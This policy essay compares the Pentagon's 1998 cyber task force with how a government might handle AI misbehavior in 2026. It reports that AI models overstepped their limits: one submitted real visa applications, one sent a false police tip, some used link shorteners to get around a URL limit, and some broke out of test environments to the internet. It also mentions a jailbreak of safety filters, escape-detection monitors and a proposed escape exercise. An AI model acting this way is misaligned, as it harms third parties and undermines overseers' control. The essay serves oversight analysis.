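| Named owner | A task force commander from 1998 | One official designs a reporting process, but nobody directs the response | Partial |
| Host with expertise | DISA, later the NSA | Commerce's testing center and the NSA each have some of the skills | Partial |
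| Category | "Domain", with a common definition from 2008 | "Super intelligence", which covers all AI | Missing |
| Power to give orders | Direction of the services' units during an alert | Export controls, but no routine power over developers | Partial |
| Workforce | About 25 posts in 1998, 133 teams by 2018 | Mostly company staff and a few outside evaluators | Missing in government |

### The six steps in 2026

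The demonstration came from the developers' own disclosures. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. The next day, the White House task force said that AI companies must report such incidents immediately. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which describes reporting as "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

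Leaders clearly noticed the incident, but it was easier to play down than Eligible Receiver. The State Department said that it had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. During Eligible Receiver, in 1997, the red team took over commanders' computers and interrupted their e-mail.

Within a week, the White House put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the September accord, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If John Hamre repeated his 1998 question about who was in charge, officials could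 now name someone for the reports and the accord, but no one who would direct the response to an incident.

Expertise is also split between the Commerce Department's testing center, which works on commercial models, and the NSA, which knows how intruders behave. In June the White House asked the NSA to check a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safety filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The NSA concluded that people could strip the filters away, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. The finding was useful, but it concerned misuse. Neither the testing center nor the NSA has taken on the role for AI misbehavior that DISA played for the first task force.

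The category is missing because "super intelligence", the administration's term, covers all AI. A budget for it could pay for Cyber Command's own AI tools as easily as for investigating a model that submits false forms. The closest thing to an official name for the problem is "model control and accountability", one of three areas the president's science advisers are studying. A working definition would also need to establish which minor cases count. Anthropic found, for example, that several Claude models had used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Officials would receive a great many reports if every such workaround counted as an incident, but would not hear about visa applications if only break-ins did.

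In June the government also showed that it can sometimes force a company to act. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that President Trump had signed an order asking developers to let officials assess advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and officials had no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Less than two weeks later the government imposed export controls, which limit who may receive a technology abroad, and Anthropic took its newest models offline entirely, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called the move unprecedented.

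Export controls are a poor substitute for a commander's authority. They can stop a company from offering a model, but they were designed to control foreign access to technology. They are little help to an official who wants a developer to hand over its records or fix a faulty test.

The government also has few people trained for this work, but it could still start with a small staff. The 1998 task force opened with only about 13 people, and they borrowed from DISA. Automated tools can search millions of records for signs of trouble, but designing good tests still takes people. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

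### Twenty visa applications

The visa incident is a good test of these arrangements because it was minor and involved no hacking. The model had to fill out a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer writes that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It did this once in May and 19 times in August.

In such tests, Anthropic has Claude attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times because models respond slightly differently each time, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). One broken practice page can therefore produce many false applications.

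Anthropic detected the problem in late September, roughly four months after the first application, and told the State Department a week or two later. The department would have had trouble noticing it first, because it had received 20 incomplete applications through a public website, and real applicants presumably leave forms unfinished too. Philadelphia's police would have had similar trouble recognizing the false murder tip, which began, "I may have information regarding this case."

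Anthropic would also have to do most of the investigating, because it has the transcripts of what the model read and did. The State Department could supply the times of the submissions, and the FBI could seek the transcripts through a court if it suspected a crime. Philadelphia police officials met with Anthropic's representatives after learning of the tip, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). The White House task force told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement but did not announce investigators of its own.

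An order to fix the problem would be harder to enforce. CISA can make civilian agencies patch their software, but the visa form had no flaw to patch, since anyone may submit it, so the repair had to happen at Anthropic. The White House task force told the company to put "concrete safeguards" in place but didn't specify the safeguards or a penalty for failure. Its statement cited no law, only the memorandum that the companies had signed, which Trump has called "morally binding".

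Anthropic decided for itself what to change. It stopped running some public tests and moved others offline, restricted the tools that let Claude read web pages, and began changing training exercises that had rewarded the model for getting around obstacles. It also built software to detect and block such actions. In the test that led to the false police tip, Claude's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but did not mention ordinary forms.

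Someone should then check that the repairs work. Anthropic tested its blocking software on the cases in its report, and the software blocked all of them. That is a reasonable minimum, but the engineers already knew those cases when they built the software, so a stronger test would use new ones. No federal body is responsible for running such a test, though the Commerce Department's center could do so if Anthropic agreed. The outside auditor that Anthropic has promised to hire might also do it, depending on the contract.

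| Stage | Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Claude's visa applications, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Air Force monitors noticed an intruder | The developer found the activity about four months after it began |
| Investigation | Joint Staff, FBI, DISA and NSA, with warrants after 23 days | The developer read its own records |
| Order to fix | No officer could order every service to install the patch | The White House demanded safeguards, and the developer chose them |
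| Check | DISA later required administrators to report compliance | No outside body had the task |

In 1998 the victims knew early that something was wrong but needed weeks to learn who was doing it. The developer in the 2026 case could identify the culprit as soon as it looked, but it did not look for months. A task force modeled on the one from 1998 would watch the government's networks for alarms, so it would probably have missed the visa applications. An organization in charge of responding to AI misbehavior would need regular access to developers' records, or developers would have to be required to search those records themselves.

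Both cases have the same gap at the third stage, where everyone involved could ask for a repair but nobody outside the organization that ran the machines could compel one. The Defense Department closed part of that gap in less than eleven months because it owned all of the machines.

### Private ownership

The Secretary of Defense could let John Campbell direct the defense of Army and Navy computers because the secretary already had authority over both services. No federal official has similar authority over OpenAI or Google. To get it, the government would need a new law, a contract or a power designed for something else, such as export controls.

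Ownership also affects what outsiders can learn. General Kevin Chilton could not get a count of his computers in 2008, but nobody had a right to refuse him one, whereas members of Congress have to ask AI companies by letter. In 2026 Casar's office asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year, and how many of those events it had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. The office later asked for the company's rules on when staff must report an incident to its leaders and to the government.

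Even invited investigators face limits. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company let it publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is plausible, and publishing the evidence could do real harm, but without it readers must largely take METR's word for the conclusions.

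The military of the 1990s resembled the private AI industry in some ways. Most military communications traveled over commercial facilities, and the services were almost as protective of their networks as private owners would have been. But an AI developer could try to escape an order by moving its business to another country or challenging the order in court, while a service could do neither once the Joint Chiefs and the secretary of defense had decided.

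If a business downloads a publicly available model and runs it on its own computers, the developer may have no records of what the model does and no way to switch it off. An official would then have to deal with thousands of users instead of a few laboratories.

### Misbehavior without an adversary

Network defenders faced intruders, which helped them present their work as combat. The known Claude break-ins involved no comparable enemy. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents.

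Most of the remedies were dull. Staff had to isolate test networks, write clearer instructions and stop rewarding workarounds in training. This work resembles the patching and configuration that military officers tended to regard as support. A military or intelligence agency that took on AI misbehavior would probably be tempted to concentrate on foreign hackers who hijack models, because that looks more like its usual mission and is better for careers.

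The reporting system that Michael is building may already combine misuse with misbehavior. Stan reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. A jailbreak is misuse, because a person talks the model out of its safeguards. Officials need to know about jailbreaks, but if they are counted together with unprompted misbehavior, a change in the total might not show whether the models were behaving better.

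The lack of an opponent also makes incidents easier to study. Investigators of Solar Sunrise could not rerun the attack to see what the teenagers would have done with different information, but Anthropic could do nearly the same with Mythos 5. Being able to rerun incidents makes careful engineering unusually productive. That approach would become less reliable if models learned to recognize tests or conceal their actions, and investigators would then need some counterintelligence practices.

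### A host that also uses AI

An agency with enough expertise to host the work will probably use AI heavily, which creates a conflict like the one in the dual-hat arrangement. Suppose NSA analysts discover that a model is very good at finding ways around the restrictions on its computer. If the NSA is responsible for AI misbehavior, it should tell the developer, who will try to train the behavior away. But the same skill may make the model better at breaking into foreign networks, so the agency's operators would prefer to keep it.

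One director could decide the question quickly, and outsiders might never learn how. The NSA faces a similar choice when it finds a software flaw, but the flaw usually exists whether or not the NSA exploits it. With AI, a large government customer could also influence how a developer trains its next model.

Michael's position raises a milder version of the problem. His department wants to use advanced AI, and he is designing the channel its suppliers will use to report their failures. Those suppliers might hesitate to send embarrassing details to an important customer, and the department might be slow to publicize a fault in a system its own forces rely on.

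An agency that does not use AI would avoid the conflict completely, but it would know little about AI. A more practical safeguard is to separate the people who receive reports from those who use the models, and to publish regular totals. The President's Review Group proposed a similar separation for the NSA in 2013.

### Five doublings

AI is changing much faster than military networks did. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

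The Defense Department took 18 months to get from Eligible Receiver to its first task force. Dividing 18 by 3.6 gives five doublings, and five doublings multiply the time horizon by 32. If models could complete one-hour tasks when the exercise took place, they would be completing 32-hour tasks by the time the task force opened. The same arithmetic gives these results for other intervals:

| Interval | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
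|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force's study period | 120 days | 1.1 | About 2 times |
| Solar Sunrise to the first task force | 11 months | 3 | About 8 times |
| Eligible Receiver to the first task force | 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| Eligible Receiver to Cyber Command | 155 months | 43 | About 9 trillion times |

The figure for Cyber Command is absurd because it implies going from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that would take about a billion years. The trend may well hold for another 18 months, but it isn't useful for predicting the next 13 years.

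The shorter comparisons are better supported. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, 20 months later, public models reached up to 27 hours, although on a newer and harder set of tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by up to 10 percent in either direction, growth over 18 months would be between 23 and 47 times.

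The time horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that one plausible kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He also could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, that could affect the doubling time as well.

A bigger limitation is that the time horizon measures ability on a particular kind of work. The models METR tested improved most on tasks with checkable answers and remained weaker where success depended on judgment. A 32-fold increase in time horizon does not mean 32 times as many incidents or as much harm. An agent that can work for days may get further before anyone notices a mistake, but it may also be better at recognizing that a government website is real.

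Governments can also move faster than the Pentagon did in the 1990s. The White House announced its task force less than 11 weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But a four-month delay in detection, as with the visa applications, is longer than one doubling. By the time investigators understand what a model did, its developer may be testing a much more capable one. Rules that depend on a particular model's abilities will become outdated quickly, while a duty to search records and a staffed phone line should stay useful for longer.

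### Reports, exercises and emergency stops

Most published proposals concern incident reporting, the easiest part of the problem to fix. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. The common terms that the first task force published for network incidents support his argument. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to AI incidents, including those during training.

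As of late November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). To encourage reporting, the White House task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could lead a company to admit a mistake early. But if the protection were too broad, a company could escape the consequences of carelessness by reporting it.

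An exercise modeled on Eligible Receiver could show whether the government can respond to a fast-moving incident, which better reporting alone would not. Officials and a developer might secretly arrange for a harmless test agent to "escape" on a Friday evening and begin submitting forms on copies of federal websites. Observers would record how long the company took to notice, whether its warning reached someone who could act, who stopped the agent, and whether anyone outside the company confirmed that it had stopped. The exercise could reveal, before a real incident, the kind of delay that held up OpenAI's Medicare warning.

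How an emergency stop works depends on where the model is running. If it is on the developer's own computers, the developer can act fastest. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic deployed software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If a model had copied itself onto strangers' servers, somebody would have to find those servers, get legal permission to enter them or persuade their owners to act, and remove the copies. The FBI and Cyber Command already do similar work against malicious software, so the comparison with network defense is strongest in this case.

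### Three possible leads

A national security agency would be the quickest choice. The NSA and Cyber Command have secure facilities and experience with intrusions, and they could examine evidence that a developer would not release publicly. The White House has leaned toward this option by choosing the director of national intelligence to chair its task force and a Pentagon official to design the reporting system. The June episode suggests that the government can reach a technical judgment and act on it within weeks.

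The main objection is that using AI conflicts with policing it, and secrecy would make this conflict hard for outsiders to detect. Another difficulty is that neither organization has the legal authority to direct a private company's operations inside the United States. Giving them that authority would worry many people who do not object to the military defending its own networks.

Congress could give a civilian regulator clear powers over every developer, including those that signed no accord. The regulator could demand records, set deadlines and publish what it learned. It would also have less reason to neglect maintenance, because it would not need to present its staff as warriors. The visa applications and the false police tip are much closer to product failures or workplace accidents, which civilian agencies routinely investigate, than to acts of war.

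Creating a regulator would take time, however, and its rules might miss the incidents that matter. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the European Union's mandatory reporting law covered the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face but may not cover future ones. California's reporting law already has that gap. The idea also has little political support in the White House. At the signing of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

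Developers have the strongest practical case for leading the response. They control the models, hold the records and employ the people who understand them. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. An outside agency could not have acted that fast because it did not have the records. Companies could also share standards and staff through a joint organization. Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

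But developers would be judging their own failures while competing for customers and investors. Anthropic voluntarily corrected its first verdict on its break-ins, but another company might not. American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body too, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once led, supervises and can overrule it. An AI version without such a regulator could expel a member for hiding an incident, but the member could keep running its models.
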